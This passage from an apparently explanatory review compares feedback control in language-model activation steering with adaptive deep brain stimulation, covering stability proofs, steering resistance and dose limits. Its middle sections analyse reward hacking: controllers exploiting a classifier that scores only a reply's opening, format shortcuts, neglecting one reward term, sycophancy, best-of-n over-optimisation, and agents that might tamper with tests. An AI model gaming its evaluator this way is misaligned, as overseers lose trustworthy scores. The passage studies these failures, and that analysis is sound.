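Nguyen and colleagues apply this theory to language models by treating the layers as the time steps. The error ē(k) is the difference in means at layer k between prompts with and without the desired property. If u(k) is the edit, the error at the next layer is approximately

ē(k+1) = A(k)·(ē(k) − u(k)) + w(k)

The matrix A(k) describes how the layer transforms a small difference in activations, averaged over prompts. The disturbance w(k) arises because individual prompts differ from the average.

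Adding this difference as a steering vector amounts to setting u(k) = K_p·ē(k), which is proportional control. Nguyen and colleagues classify several common methods as proportional control, including activation addition, directional ablation (which removes the part of an activation that lies along a chosen direction) and Mean-AcT. The sequential version of Mean-AcT recalculates the average difference at each layer after steering the layers before it. Because they use proportional control, these methods should all leave a steady-state error. Even at K_p = 1, where the edit cancels the whole average error at one layer, the disturbance creates a new error by the next layer.

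PID Steering adds integral and derivative terms to proportional control, computing both across layers. In theory, the integral term removes the part of the disturbance in directions an edit can reach, and the derivative term reduces the first overshoot. The researchers checked this on an untrained network with 150 layers and on Qwen2.5-3B, a small trained model. With proportional control alone, part of the original error persisted through the layers. Adding the integral term removed this error after a large overshoot, which the derivative term made much smaller.

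The practical gains were modest. On 1,000 prompts that tend to draw out toxic text, a classifier labelled these shares of the replies toxic:

| Model | No steering | Sequential Mean-AcT | With PID Steering |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | 4.17% | 0.68% | 0.51% |
| Llama 3 8B | 5.80% | 1.21% | 0.72% |

Most of the reduction came from Mean-AcT itself. The further improvement was about as large as the variation between runs, which was 0.2 percentage points for Gemma and 0.4 to 0.5 for Llama. MMLU accuracy was half a point lower than with Mean-AcT for Gemma and slightly higher for Llama.

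### What the stability results assume

The proofs assume that each layer is nearly linear around the desired activations, that no layer amplifies an error by more than a factor of M, that the disturbance is bounded, and that the gains are fixed. Proportional control is then stable if the gain K_p is within 1/M of 1, and the error stays within a bound that grows with the disturbance. The proofs treat curvature in the layers as extra disturbance, but the argument that this extra disturbance is bounded assumes the loop is already stable, so it is partly circular.

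For the integral term, the stated condition is q + M·K_i < 1, where q limits how much of the error survives proportional control from one layer to the next. The published proof of this condition contains a sign error. It tracks the sizes of the error and the accumulated sum with a matrix whose characteristic equation should be

λ² − (1 + q)λ + q − M·K_i = 0

but the proof has +M·K_i at the end. With the correct sign, one root is always greater than 1, so the argument does not establish stability.

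The condition also does not always guarantee stability. For example, if every layer reverses the error along a single direction (A = −1), with K_p = 1 and K_i = 0.5, then q is 0 and M is 1. These values satisfy the condition, but the sum and the error both grow without limit. The condition does guarantee stability for a single direction that every layer multiplies by the same positive number. Real layers may be close to this case, since Nguyen and colleagues cite evidence that errors in unsteered models point in roughly the same direction from layer to layer. Their experiments therefore support the method better than the theorem does.

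The safe gains also appear to be small. With K_p = 1, the researchers put the upper limit on K_i at 0.23 for Gemma 2 9B and about 0.14 for Gemma 2 2B. These limits imply that a layer could amplify an error roughly four to seven times. In their toxicity tests on Gemma 2 2B, a K_i of 0.05 gave most of the benefit, well below that model's limit.

Even a correct stability proof would cover only the average prompt. PID Steering computes its vectors from training prompts and then applies them unchanged, so feedback operates only while the developer builds the vectors, not when someone uses the model. An unusual prompt therefore gets the same edits as any other. A model also has only a few dozen layers, which may be too few for an error to settle.

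### Feedback through generated text

In a language model, a second loop runs across tokens. The model chooses each token based on the text so far, so an edit can change the text, which can then change the controller's later readings. Unlike the loop across layers, this one has no fixed length. It also has a delay. The Gemma controller detects the effect of an edit at the next token at the earliest, and a change in tone or topic may take several sentences to appear.

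Belitsky, Kopiczko and colleagues (2025) argue in *KV Cache Steering for Controlling Frozen LLMs* that repeated edits accumulate across layers and tokens, so small changes compound into "oversteering". They instead change the model's stored attention data once, after the model has read the prompt and before it starts to reply. Later tokens still draw on the altered data, but the method makes no further edits.

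The argument is plausible, but the main results measure accuracy on reasoning questions, not accumulation. Ordinary steering usually scored close to the unsteered model. The largest loss was about four points, for a one-billion-parameter Llama on questions about everyday physics. On school mathematics, the one-time edit sometimes scored worse than ordinary steering.

By contrast, *Distributed Interpretability and Control for Large Language Models* (2026) reports "stable, monotonic behavioral shifts" when steering Llama and Qwen models of 4 to 70 billion parameters throughout generation, though it warns that excessive strength may damage fluency. "Monotonic" means that a stronger edit produced a larger shift, which does not show what happens over a long reply. Both projects also used fixed vectors, so neither tested a controller whose edits depend on text it has already influenced.

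A developer could test the loop's stability by adding a brief disturbance, such as one off-topic sentence, to a half-finished reply. If the controller's readings and edits return to normal over the next few hundred tokens, the loop is stable for that disturbance. If they swing more and more widely, the gain is too high.

### Artefacts and timing in brain stimulators

In brain stimulators, the measurement itself can destabilise the loop because the stimulation pulses swamp the recording. Meidahl and colleagues describe the standard solution for an electrode with four contacts, in which the device stimulates through one of the two middle contacts and compares the voltages on either side of it, so that interference reaching both sides equally cancels out. This leaves the clinician with fewer places to stimulate. If the cancellation is incomplete, the device can respond to its own pulses, as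 happened in a few patients whose stimulators kept triggering themselves.

On-off devices can also switch too quickly. A sudden rise in stimulation may cause tingling, so designers make the current ramp up gradually, and they may impose a lock-out period before the device can start again. Both measures prevent rapid switching but add delay to the loop.

Timing matters most when the controlled system has a rhythm of its own. Meidahl and colleagues compare tremor to a child's swing, where the same push can add to the motion or oppose it depending on when it comes. In two monkeys with a Parkinson-like condition, short bursts of stimulation worked better than continuous stimulation when they came 80 milliseconds after a nerve cell fired in the motor cortex, and this delay was critical. In a small trial, pulses timed to the tremor gave clinically significant relief to three of five patients with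 essential tremor, but no test lasted longer than 30 seconds. In some patients, the tremor became too weak for the device to identify its phase, so the pulses became effectively random, but the tremor stayed suppressed.

### Self-tuning gains

A gain that suits a patient today may be wrong in a year, because the disease progresses and the contact between electrode and tissue changes. Fleming, Orłowski and colleagues (2020), in *Self-Tuning Deep Brain Stimulation Controller for Suppression of Beta Oscillations*, designed a controller that adjusts its own gain θ:

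u(t) = −θ(t)·x(t)

τ·dθ/dt = |x(t)| − σθ(t)

Here x is the activity of the subthalamic nucleus relative to its resting level. The gain rises while activity is abnormal, and the term σθ makes it decay once the activity subsides. The constant τ sets how fast the gain adjusts.

The researchers proved that this works in a simplified model of two connected groups of neurons, provided that one group's connections to itself are weak enough. Average activity then falls to a level they can make as low as they like by reducing σ. They next simulated a more detailed network with 100 neurons in each group, using a version of the controller that raises the gain only in response to beta activity. This version suppressed beta activity with less power than fixed-gain controllers, even when they changed the target, the background activity or the electrode's electrical resistance. All of these results come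 from models of the brain, not from patients.

In the simplified model, any fixed gain above a certain minimum is stable, whereas the one-number loop also had a maximum. One reason for the difference is that the proof assumes the stimulation responds instantly to the neurons' activity. A real device needs time to filter and process its recording, and this delay would probably impose a maximum too, which self-tuning could then exceed. If interference holds the measured activity at a constant level b, self-tuning brings the gain to b/σ, so the small σ that gives good suppression also gives a strong response to a faulty sensor.

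### When the controlled system changes

Brains adapt to stimulation. People with essential tremor can gradually lose the benefit of conventional stimulation, and some develop an unsteady walk. Adaptation may also help. Meidahl and colleagues report that in an early trial of adaptive stimulation, the device tended to be on for less and less of the time, which might reflect helpful short-term changes in the brain. Either change alters how strongly the system responds to the controller. If the response in the one-number loop doubles from 0.5 to 1, the highest stable gain falls from 3.8 to 1.9, so a loop that was stable at K = 3 diverges even though the controller hasn't changed.

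A language model can react to steering within a single reply, although it cannot adapt over months because its weights do not change during use. In *Endogenous Resistance to Activation Steering in Language Models*, McKenzie, Pepper and colleagues (2026) asked five models to explain everyday topics while steering them towards an unrelated concept. In one example, Llama-3.3-70B was asked to explain probability while a vector steered it towards body positions. It began to write about standing and sitting, then wrote "Wait, I made a mistake!" and gave a mostly correct explanation while the steering continued.

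Such recoveries were rare. Llama-3.3-70B restarted and improved in 3.8% of about 4,900 steered replies, and four smaller models did so in less than 1%. No restarts occurred in 7,892 replies without steering. The count misses any recovery that the model did not put into words. The large model also differs from the others in design and training, so the comparison does not show that size is the cause.

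Much of the effect comes from the text the model has already written. When McKenzie and colleagues gave an unsteered copy of the model the off-topic opening of a steered reply, it restarted in 7% to 13.5% of cases and nearly always succeeded. The steered model restarted in 2% to 3% of comparable cases and succeeded about half the time. The model can therefore recover by reading its own irrelevant words, without detecting the edit to its activations.

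It is harder to explain why the model stays on topic after a restart. Under steering, continuations scored 8.7 out of 100 for relevance with no preceding text and 30.4 after an on-topic passage, while the model's own text after a restart scored 54.5. The researchers conclude that recent on-topic text accounts for about half of the recovery. Some of the remaining gap may come from selection, because the comparison used only replies in which the model had already recovered. Internal features also seem to contribute, since switching off 26 SAE features associated with self-correction lowered the recovery rate from 3.8% to 2.8%, and switching off random features did not lower it.

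The base model may therefore resist a feedback controller. The experiments used vectors of constant strength, but in a controller with an integral term, the model's recovery would count as a growing error and make the controller steer harder, even if the resistance was correct. Resistance can protect a model against a malicious edit, but it can also weaken a safety edit, and McKenzie and colleagues note that the model cannot distinguish between them. Developers can also change the amount of resistance by accident. An instruction to get back on track after going off topic raised the share of replies with a restart from 7.4% to 31.7%, so a new system prompt could change how an already tested controller behaves.

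### Why a reward-trained network has no such guarantee

A PID controller has three gains, and an engineer with a model of the controlled system can calculate which values keep the loop stable. A neural network's gain can vary with its input, so it may respond weakly to a small change in the reading in one case and very strongly in another. Training on reward doesn't limit the strongest response unless the reward penalises it. Babu and colleagues support their reward-trained controller with task results, which show that it worked in the situations they simulated.

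The Gemma controller is an extreme case because it adds only the highest-scoring feature. If two features have nearly equal scores, a tiny change in the activations can make the controller replace one full-size edit with another. It could in principle switch back and forth at every token, like an on-off stimulator without a lock-out period.

Limiting how steeply the network responds can restore a guarantee of stability, but the limit may be strict. Suppose a network chooses u from x in the one-number loop, and nothing else is known about it. The loop settles, even with a delayed reading, if the network's output never changes by more than 0.2 times the change in its input. Proportional control was stable up to a gain of 3.8 because its corrections always push towards the target, but the limit for the network is lower because the network might push away from it.

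Another option is to let the network choose the gain of a simple controller from a tested range. This is safer than letting it choose the edit freely, but testing each gain separately is not enough. When the reading is one step late, constant gains of 0 and 1.99 are both stable. But if the target is zero and the network cycles through gains of 0, 1.99 and 1.99, x grows by about 6% every three steps. A developer would also have to limit how fast the gain can change, or test the sequences the network produces.

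A cap on the size of the edit is easier to enforce. If u stays between −1 and 1, x in the example ends up between −5 and 5 whatever the network does. This works because x shrinks when u is zero. A language model may not recover this way, since one bad sentence can set the direction of the rest of a reply. A cap also doesn't prevent oscillation within its limits.

Meidahl and colleagues suggest monitoring the loop while it runs. Their example is an index that multiplies each error by the time elapsed and adds up the results, so persistent errors count most. The index needs very little computing power, and a device could use it to determine when to leave adaptive mode. It would detect oscillation, or a controller that never reaches its target.

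Stability analysis would not catch a controller that steadily holds the wrong state. Suppose the sensor in the one-number loop reads 2 units too high. A controller with an integral term brings the reading to exactly 10 and keeps it there, while the true value stays at 8. The measured error is zero, and the loop passes every stability test. Nosrati and colleagues hope that stability analysis will help give language models "reliable and bounded outputs", but a model that consistently complies with harmful requests also has bounded outputs. The JSON rule described earlier showed this problem on a small scale, since it held its target while the models became less safe.

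## How can a reward-trained controller game its reward?

A sensor that reads too high can make a stable controller hold the wrong state. Reward training can make such an error worse, because it changes the controller to raise its score. If the evaluator that assigns the score makes mistakes, training moves the controller towards behaviour that scores well because of them. This can happen without any intent to cheat, since each update makes high-scoring actions more likely.

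### An evaluator that overcounts

Suppose a developer can apply steering of strength u, and its true benefit is 4u − u². The evaluator overestimates the benefit by 4u, so its score is 8u − u².

| Dose u | True benefit | Evaluator's score |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 3 | 7 |
| 2 | 4 | 12 |
| 3 | 3 | 15 |
| 4 | 0 | 16 |
| 5 | −5 | 15 |

The true benefit is greatest at a dose of u = 2, but the score peaks at u = 4, where the true benefit is zero. A controller trained on this score would settle at twice the best dose, and its score would rise steadily during training. The evaluator ranks every pair of doses between 0 and 2 correctly, so a developer who tested it only in that range would find nothing wrong.

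The evaluator's error changes which dose scores highest only if the error varies with the dose. If the evaluator added 4 to every score, the highest-scoring dose would still be 2. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) makes the same general point that constant errors make scores inaccurate without changing their ranking. If the error is k·u, where u is the dose, training settles at u = 2 + k/2, where the true benefit is 4 − k²/4. An error of k = 1 removes a sixteenth of the benefit, k = 4 removes all of it, and k = 5 leaves the user worse off than with no steering.

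Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models*, call the difference between the true objective r* and the proxy reward r̃ the proxy gap:

Δ(x, y) = r*(x, y) − r̃(x, y)

Here x is the prompt and y the output. In the example, the gap is −4u. Reward hacking occurs when optimisation makes outputs with a higher r̃ and a lower r* more likely. Early in training, a high score usually goes with good quality. Strong optimisation then pushes the system towards outputs that were rare in the evaluator's training data, where the score is least reliable. This is a particular concern for activation editing, which can put a model into states it never reaches by itself.

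Wang and colleagues also sort reward hacking by what the system exploits. The system may exaggerate surface features such as length or flattery, reach the right answer by a shortcut and invent the reasoning, exploit a judge's biases, or tamper with the tests. An activation controller cannot rewrite a test file itself, but it could steer a coding agent that can. If the agent's tampering raised the score, training would reinforce the activation changes that led to it. None of the activation controllers described so far has steered an agent that could tamper with its tests.

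### One classifier for training and testing

Cho and colleagues trained and tested their refusal controller with the same classifier, so, as they acknowledge, its gain of 7.66 percentage points on HarmBench partly reflects optimisation against the evaluator. They also compared the controller with simpler ways of choosing a feature:

| How the feature was chosen | Refusal rate on HarmBench |
|---|---|
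| No steering | 41.5% |
| Random feature | 45.4% |
| Random feature from the permitted set | 47.0% |
| Gemma's most active feature | 48.0% |
| Learned policy without the permitted set | 48.7% |
| Learned policy with the permitted set | 49.1% |

The gap between random and learned steering is weak evidence that the gain is real. It has been offered as partial evidence because random steering never optimises against the classifier. But the classifier scored both, and a policy that had learned to exploit it would also beat random steering.

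The most-active-feature result is more informative. That rule chooses features without a reward, yet it scored within 1.1 points of the controller, whose results varied by about 1.6 points between runs. Reward training seems to have added little to the score on this task, whether by improving refusals or by exploiting the classifier.

It also seems unlikely that the controller simply made every reply sound like a refusal. That would have hurt Gemma's score on the harmless requests in XSTest, but the score rose slightly. Subtler forms of exploitation remain possible because the classifier scored only the first 32 tokens. A reply that began with a refusal and then complied would have earned the full reward.

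The controller's log does not show whether it gamed its reward. On HarmBench, its choices were as concentrated as if it had used about 19 features equally often, compared with about 800 on mathematics problems (assuming the reported entropies use natural logarithms). Cho and colleagues interpret this as a sign that the task is focused and needs few features. But a controller that had found a few features for producing phrases the classifier recognises would leave a similar log. People would have to read the replies to know which had happened.

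This check matters most for the version that intervenes at many layers. It reached 87% on the same classifier, and a gain that large could come from much better refusals or from exploiting the classifier much more thoroughly.

A clearer case of evaluator exploitation comes from prompt optimisation, in which a program searches for better instructions and leaves the model unchanged. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* cites a prompt change that raised a measure of the system's explanations from 23.1% to 80.0%. It did so by making the system copy expected wording, without making it more precise at identifying defects. In a separate case, corrupted labels led the optimiser to delete correct rules. Both cases involve changes to text, but training a controller on similar scores would create the same incentive.

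### A cheaper route to the right answer

An accurate evaluator can still reward something its designers did not intend. On MMLU, the reward was one for the correct letter and zero otherwise. Without steering, Gemma sometimes replied with an asterisk or a blank space, which scored zero even if the model could have identified the right option. The controller could therefore raise its reward either by improving Gemma's answers or by making Gemma reply with a letter.

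It mostly did the second. The average gain over three runs was 3.31 points. In a separate matched run, Cho and colleagues measured how much of the gain came from format:

| Condition | MMLU accuracy |
|---|---|
| No steering | 51.50% |
| Output restricted to A, B, C or D | 55.19% |
| Controller | 55.55% |

Restricting the output accounts for 3.69 of the 4.05 points gained in this run, about 91%. The remaining 0.36 points are not much larger than the variation between runs, which was about 0.2 points. Adding the controller to a fine-tuned version of Gemma raised accuracy from 55.7% to 56.1%, which is some further evidence of a small real effect. Even so, most of the gain is not evidence of better knowledge or reasoning.

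Whether this counts as reward hacking depends on what the designers wanted. A model that answers in the required format is more useful than one that prints an asterisk, and the controller's solution involved no deception. But a one-line restriction on the output achieves almost the same result without changing the activations. The learned solution may also have a drawback, since the controller trained on MMLU reduced Gemma's accuracy on mathematics by about ten points.

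A reward that checks only the final answer allows other shortcuts. Wang and colleagues point out that a valid argument and a fabricated one earn the same score if both end in the right answer. The reward for school mathematics checks only the final answer, so a controller could raise accuracy while making the written reasoning less faithful. Readers could not detect this from Cho and colleagues' accuracy figures.

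### Favouring one term of a mixed reward

Designers often add a second term to the reward to prevent side effects. The reward for the robot controller CTRL-STEER had a steering term, for the arm's height or speed, and a task term, for completing the job. The task term protects the task, but having two terms also lets the controller increase its total reward by improving one and neglecting the other.

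Babu and colleagues tested CTRL-STEER on four groups of simulated tasks from the LIBERO benchmark. The table shows their results averaged over the four groups.

| Method | Speed when steering speed (cm/s) | Task success | Height when steering height (m) | Task success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No steering | 14.24 | 71.4% | 0.792 | 71.4% |
| Fixed, strength 5 | 14.40 | 71.6% | 0.791 | 70.8% |
| Fixed, strength 10 | 14.14 | 57.9% | 0.790 | 71.3% |
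| Fixed, strength 20 | 12.31 | 1.8% | 0.756 | 27.4% |
| Rule-based feedback | 14.26 | 72.5% | 0.791 | 71.0% |
| Reward-trained controller | 14.21 | 76.1% | 0.787 | 73.9% |

The reward-trained speed controller raised task success from 71.37% to 76.12% but did not make the arm faster. In each group of tasks, the arm's average speed was within about 0.2 cm/s of the unsteered robot's. Success rose by 8.5 percentage points on long tasks, 5.5 on tasks with varied goals, 4.5 on tasks with varied objects and 0.5 on tasks with varied positions. The height controller also raised task success slightly without increasing average height.

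Each average covers 800 attempts, 20 for each of 40 tasks. By a rough calculation, the gain in success when steering speed is about twice its standard error, so it is probably real. The smaller gain when steering height could easily be due to chance.

Babu and colleagues interpret these results as a deliberate trade-off, in which the controller steers when it is safe and eases off when steering would endanger the task. For example, it reduces the upward push while the arm is putting a mug into a microwave, and it reduces the push for speed in cluttered scenes to avoid knocking objects over.

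The other interpretation is that the controller learned to earn the reward for task success and largely ignored speed. Babu and colleagues trained a separate controller for each task and included success in the simulator in the reward. Each controller could therefore have learned to use the ten motion neurons to correct the robot's mistakes on its task, whatever the robot's speed.

If the first account is right and the controller eases off only at risky moments, the arm should still move faster where it can move freely. Babu and colleagues devised a measure to test this, which counts only movement above 20 cm/s and records how far the speed exceeds that threshold. The average over the four groups fell slightly, from 3.01 cm/s without steering to 2.95 cm/s with the reward-trained controller. The evidence on LIBERO therefore favours the second account.

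Babu and colleagues also used a simulator called SimplerEnv to run pick-and-place tasks from BridgeData V2, a dataset of real robot demonstrations. There the controller did what its name suggests:

| Method | Average speed (cm/s) | Task success | Area above height threshold | Task success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No steering | 16.93 | 40.0% | 39.15 | 40.0% |
| Fixed, strength 20 | 25.18 | 14.9% | 47.96 | 12.5% |
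| Rule-based feedback | 18.90 | 45.8% | 47.28 | 46.0% |
| Reward-trained controller | 21.38 | 48.9% | 48.13 | 47.6% |

Speed rose by 26% and task success by almost nine points, so the method can improve both terms at once. Fixed steering made the arm even faster but failed at most tasks, which supports the claim that the controller was managing a real trade-off on that benchmark. It is unclear why the same design raised speed on one benchmark but not the other, though the LIBERO tasks may have left less room to move faster without failing.

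The area measure in the last table adds up how far the arm is above a set height over the whole attempt, so longer attempts can score higher. On a second robot model, X-VLA, strong fixed steering raised the area from 162 to 627, although the arm's average height fell from 1.041 to 1.020 metres and its 95th-percentile height also fell. Task success dropped from 59% to 25%, so the area most likely rose because failed attempts ran longer. The reward-trained controller raised the area to 400 with 60% success, but the arm's average height fell slightly, to 1.037 metres, so some of the gain in area may come from slower attempts.

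A reward given at every step can create the same problem in training. Suppose an attempt ends once the task is complete, and the arm stays one metre up throughout. Finishing at step 450 of 900 gives the controller 450 points for height plus the task reward λ, while never finishing gives it 900 points. With λ = 100, failing scores higher, 900 points against 550, but with λ = 1,000, finishing does, 1,450 against 900. The LIBERO controllers evidently did not learn to stall, since their success rates rose, but the example shows that the weight alone can determine which term a controller maximizes at the expense of the other.

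### A better reading without a better outcome

A controller rewarded for the value of a signal can change the signal without changing the condition it represents. In adaptive brain stimulation, the obvious risk is a controller rewarded only for lowering beta power. Stimulation generally lowers beta power, so the controller would have no reason to avoid a dose that slurred the patient's speech. It might even score well while the patient has a resting tremor, because beta activity is low then.

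This is an inference from how the signal behaves. The controllers in most patient trials followed rules set by clinicians, so they could not learn to exploit anything. Gao, Feng and colleagues trained stimulation controllers with reinforcement learning, but their end-of-session symptom measures would help reveal a controller that improved only the brain signal.

There is direct evidence that a probe's reading can change in artificial networks without a corresponding change in behaviour. In the gridworld experiment, steering to change a probe's prediction affected the network's route no more than steering in a random direction did. Optimising against probes can make them uninformative, because it favours any change that alters the reading, even if the behaviour stays the same.

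The risk is greatest when the probe reads the same layer that the controller edits, because the edit can then directly change the probe's reading. A controller rewarded for that reading could increase its reward as far as its dose limit allows without improving the model's replies.

### Rewards taken from pleasure or approval

A reward can also come from the feelings of whoever receives the intervention. In 1954, James Olds and Peter Milner reported that rats would press a lever to deliver brief electrical pulses to certain parts of their own brains, some of them hundreds of times an hour. The rats kept pressing even though the pulses brought them no food or other benefit. In later experiments, hungry rats sometimes chose the pulses over food.

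Russell Portenoy and colleagues described a human case in *Compulsive thalamic self-stimulation* (1986). Surgeons had implanted an electrode in a woman's thalamus, a relay deep in the brain, to treat chronic pain, and she could adjust the stimulation herself. It also produced erotic sensations. Eventually she stimulated herself throughout the day and neglected her hygiene and family. She developed a sore on the finger she used to turn the dial, and she tampered with the device to strengthen the stimulation. At times she asked her family to limit her access to it, then demanded it back.

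This case shows why a patient's wish for more stimulation is an unsafe reward for an automatic controller. The stimulation had changed the judgement the patient would normally have used to decide when to stop, and a controller trained to satisfy her moment-to-moment wishes would have kept raising the dose. However, she controlled the dose herself, without an algorithm, and a single case doesn't show how often this happens.

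The nearest equivalent in language models is a reward based on users' approval. Wang and colleagues list sycophancy, or telling people what they want to hear, as a common result of training on human preferences. A controller trained on thumbs-up ratings might also learn to amplify features that make the model flatter users or agree with them.

A closer match would be a controller whose base model graded its own replies while the controller was editing its activations. The controller could raise its reward by making the model grade more generously. Developers can avoid this by grading with an unedited copy of the model. Both possibilities are hypotheses about activation controllers, and the medical case is not evidence that either occurs.

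### Over-optimisation while the model runs

A proxy reward can also cause harm after training if a program uses it to choose or edit replies. In the simplest such method, best-of-n sampling, the model writes n replies, a reward model scores them, and the program returns the highest-scoring one. Increasing n optimises more strongly for the proxy reward.

Leo Gao, John Schulman and Jacob Hilton measured the effect systematically in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2023). Nobody can measure the true quality of a reply exactly, so they used one reward model as the "gold" standard and trained smaller ones to imitate it. As they optimised harder against an imitation, the gold score rose and then fell. For best-of-n sampling, they fitted the gold score with the curve d(α − βd), where d is the square root of the KL divergence from the original model. This curve has the same shape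 as 4u − u², the true benefit in the opening example.

*Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (Khalaf, Mayrink Verdun and colleagues, 2025) compares reward hacking to the winner's curse in auctions, where the highest bidder is often the one who most overestimated the item's value. Similarly, the highest-scoring reply is often one that the reward model overrated, and the more replies the model scores, the more chances it has to overrate one.

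This can happen quickly. Suppose the reward model ranks replies perfectly, except that the 5% it scores highest are worthless. Let the true quality of every other reply equal its rank, from 0 for the lowest to 0.95. If the highest-scoring of n sampled replies is chosen, its expected quality is n/(n + 1) × 0.95ⁿ⁺¹.

| Replies to choose from | Chance of choosing a worthless reply | Expected true quality |
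|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 0.45 |
| 4 | 19% | 0.62 |
| 10 | 40% | 0.52 |
| 50 | 92% | 0.07 |

In this example, quality is highest with four replies. Khalaf and colleagues call such a point the hacking threshold. Beyond it, true reward falls even though the proxy reward and the KL divergence keep rising. With 14 or more replies, the user would do better with a single reply and no selection.

The true reward does not always rise and then fall as optimisation grows stronger. Khalaf and colleagues proved that for best-of-n and a family of similar methods, it has at most one turning point, so it may improve throughout, decline throughout, improve and then decline, or decline and then improve. They also trained small reward models on up to 80,000 pairs of replies labelled by a larger reward model, in some runs with a quarter of the labels wrong. Optimising against some of these small models made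 the true reward rise and then fall. The scores of others conflicted with the larger model's from the start, so it was best not to optimise against them at all.

A safety filter that is right on average can still give little protection if the few unsafe replies it misses get the highest reward scores. *Safety Hacking in Constrained Best-of-N Inference-time Scaling* (Wachi, Tanabe and Akimoto, 2026) studies systems that generate n replies, discard those a safety classifier rejects, and return the highest-scoring reply that remains. If unsafe replies that pass the filter tend to score very high, a larger n makes the system more likely to return one. Suppose 1% of all replies are unsafe, pass the filter and outscore every safe reply. The chance of returning one of them is 1 − 0.99ⁿ, which is 63% for 100 replies and 99% for 500.

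One experiment used 714 harmful prompts and 256 replies to each from a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model. Llama Guard, a safety classifier from Meta, filtered the replies, a reward model ranked those that passed, and a different classifier judged whether the chosen reply was unsafe. With the reward model Beaver, the share of unsafe choices rose from 9.1% with one reply per prompt to 13.4% with 256. With another reward model, Skywork, it fell to 6.8%. The replies and the filter were identical, so the difference came entirely from how the two reward models ranked the replies that passed.

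Wachi and colleagues found that only 1.6% of cases had no safe reply to choose from, whichever reward model they used. In the other cases where an unsafe reply was chosen, the reward model had scored it above every safe one. This happened in 11.7% of cases with Beaver and 5.3% with Skywork. As n grew, Beaver gave higher scores to the replies it chose, but GPT-5 mini, which rated replies for both safety and usefulness, gave them lower ratings.

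These results are about choosing among replies that the model wrote without steering. An activation controller changes the replies themselves, so the proof by Khalaf and colleagues does not apply to it. Wachi and colleagues suggest that methods which repeatedly steer towards a high score may amplify a filter's mistakes more strongly, but they did not test any such methods.

There is some evidence of reward gaming from activation editing itself. When RE-Control took too many steps, its reward rose again while the text became incoherent. Pref-CTRL showed a milder form of the same problem when trained with the margin loss alone. Both problems appeared in laboratory tests of settings that the researchers did not use for their main results.

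### Has a deployed controller done this?

None of these studies documents a deployed activation controller gaming its reward. Cho and colleagues tested their controller on benchmarks, and Babu and colleagues tested theirs in simulators, so neither served ordinary users. Brain stimulators run in patients' homes, but the learned controllers that Gao, Feng and colleagues built ran only in supervised clinic sessions.

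The lack of a documented case of a controller gaming its reward is weak evidence that these controllers are safe. Gaming the reward produces high scores, so a developer who monitors only those scores would record the failure as a success.

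## How much intervention is safe, and what should happen when the controller fails?

A controller can get a high reward while failing, so developers need protections that don't depend on the reward. One is a limit on the dose, which is how much the controller can change the activations. Another is a fallback mode, a state developers choose in advance for when they can no longer trust the controller. Engineers of brain stimulators have used dose limits for decades, and doctors have learned from serious accidents that switching a stimulator off is not always safe.

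### Charge limits for brain tissue

Each pulse from a stimulator drives electrical charge through a metal contact into the tissue. The risk of damage depends on the charge in one phase of the pulse, Q, and on the charge density, D, which is Q divided by the contact's surface area. In 1992 Shannon proposed a boundary between harmless and damaging combinations:

log D = k − log Q

The logarithms are to base 10, Q is in microcoulombs (µC) and D is in microcoulombs per square centimetre. The equation is the same as D × Q = 10ᵏ, so for a given k, a pulse with more charge must have a lower charge density. Shannon put the boundary at a k between 1.5 and 2.0.

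The US Food and Drug Administration approved a simpler limit for deep brain stimulators of 30 µC/cm² for contacts of 0.06 cm² (Li, Frederick and colleagues, *NeurostimML*, 2024). A pulse at that limit carries 1.8 µC, which gives k = log(30 × 1.8) ≈ 1.73, within Shannon's range.

A common setting is far below both limits. A current of 3 milliamps for 60 microseconds delivers 0.18 µC. Through a 0.06 cm² contact, that is 3 µC/cm², a tenth of the permitted density. Stronger settings come much closer. *Selection of stimulus parameters for deep brain stimulation* (Kuncel and Grill, 2004) gives typical ranges of 1 to 3.5 volts and 60 to 210 microseconds. The top of both ranges produces 24.5 µC/cm² if the resistance is 500 ohms, the paper's cautious assumption. Two stimulators examined in the paper offered 25,480 combinations of voltage, pulse width and frequency, and only about half stayed within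 the limit.

The evidence for these numbers is weaker than their precision suggests. Shannon's data came from cats with electrodes on the surface of the brain, in experiments that lasted hours, whereas patients receive stimulation for years. He offered the equation as a starting point for planning further animal studies, and wrote that a fuller model would include pulse rate, pulse duration and length of exposure.

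Li, Frederick and colleagues tested the equation on 387 combinations of settings from 58 studies. About half of the combinations had damaged tissue. With the best value of k, the equation classified 63.9% of them correctly, compared with about 51% for calling every combination harmless. A machine-learning model that also considered factors such as frequency and hours of stimulation per day reached 88.3%. That figure may be somewhat too high, because the researchers split the combinations at random, so similar settings from one study could appear in both the training and the test data.

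The equation can be too strict or too lenient. Stimulation inside the inner ear at more than 100 µC/cm² did not reduce auditory nerve cell function, but very small electrodes damaged tissue at doses the equation allows. For an electrode of 2,000 square micrometres, a k of 1.85 permits about 38 nanocoulombs per phase, but researchers who studied electrodes of this size set the threshold at 4 nanocoulombs.

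Experts also disagree on how cautious the 30 µC/cm² limit is. Kuncel and Grill, who modelled how current is distributed around a contact, call it "a liberal estimate", while *Hypothalamic Deep Brain Stimulation Reduces Weight Gain in an Obesity-Animal Model* describes it as conservative.

### The range a clinician sets

The charge limit is a poor guide to side effects, because stimulation that leaves tissue unharmed can still slur a patient's speech. Animal studies suggest that 3 milliamps can affect nerve cells and fibres up to 5 millimetres from the electrode contact, which is far enough to reach the tracts around the subthalamic nucleus.

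For those, the clinician has to find a lower range for each patient, between the weakest dose that helps and the strongest that causes no troublesome side effects, as in Bocci and colleagues' trial. This takes time because symptoms respond at different speeds. Kuncel and Grill report that tremor usually improves at once and rigidity within a minute, while slowness can take hours or days to improve fully.

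The same setting can also deliver different doses over time. When a stimulator holds the voltage constant, the current depends on the electrical resistance of the electrode and tissue. According to Wu and colleagues, this resistance fluctuates in the first three months after surgery. If it fell from 1,000 to 750 ohms, a 3-volt setting would deliver 4 milliamps instead of 3. Devices that hold the current constant avoid this problem.

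Developers of activation controllers need both kinds of limit. The first, equivalent to the tissue-damage limit, is the strength at which any model output becomes incoherent. The second, equivalent to the clinician's range, is narrower and depends on the model, the task and the behaviours the developer wants to protect.

### Vector length and output change

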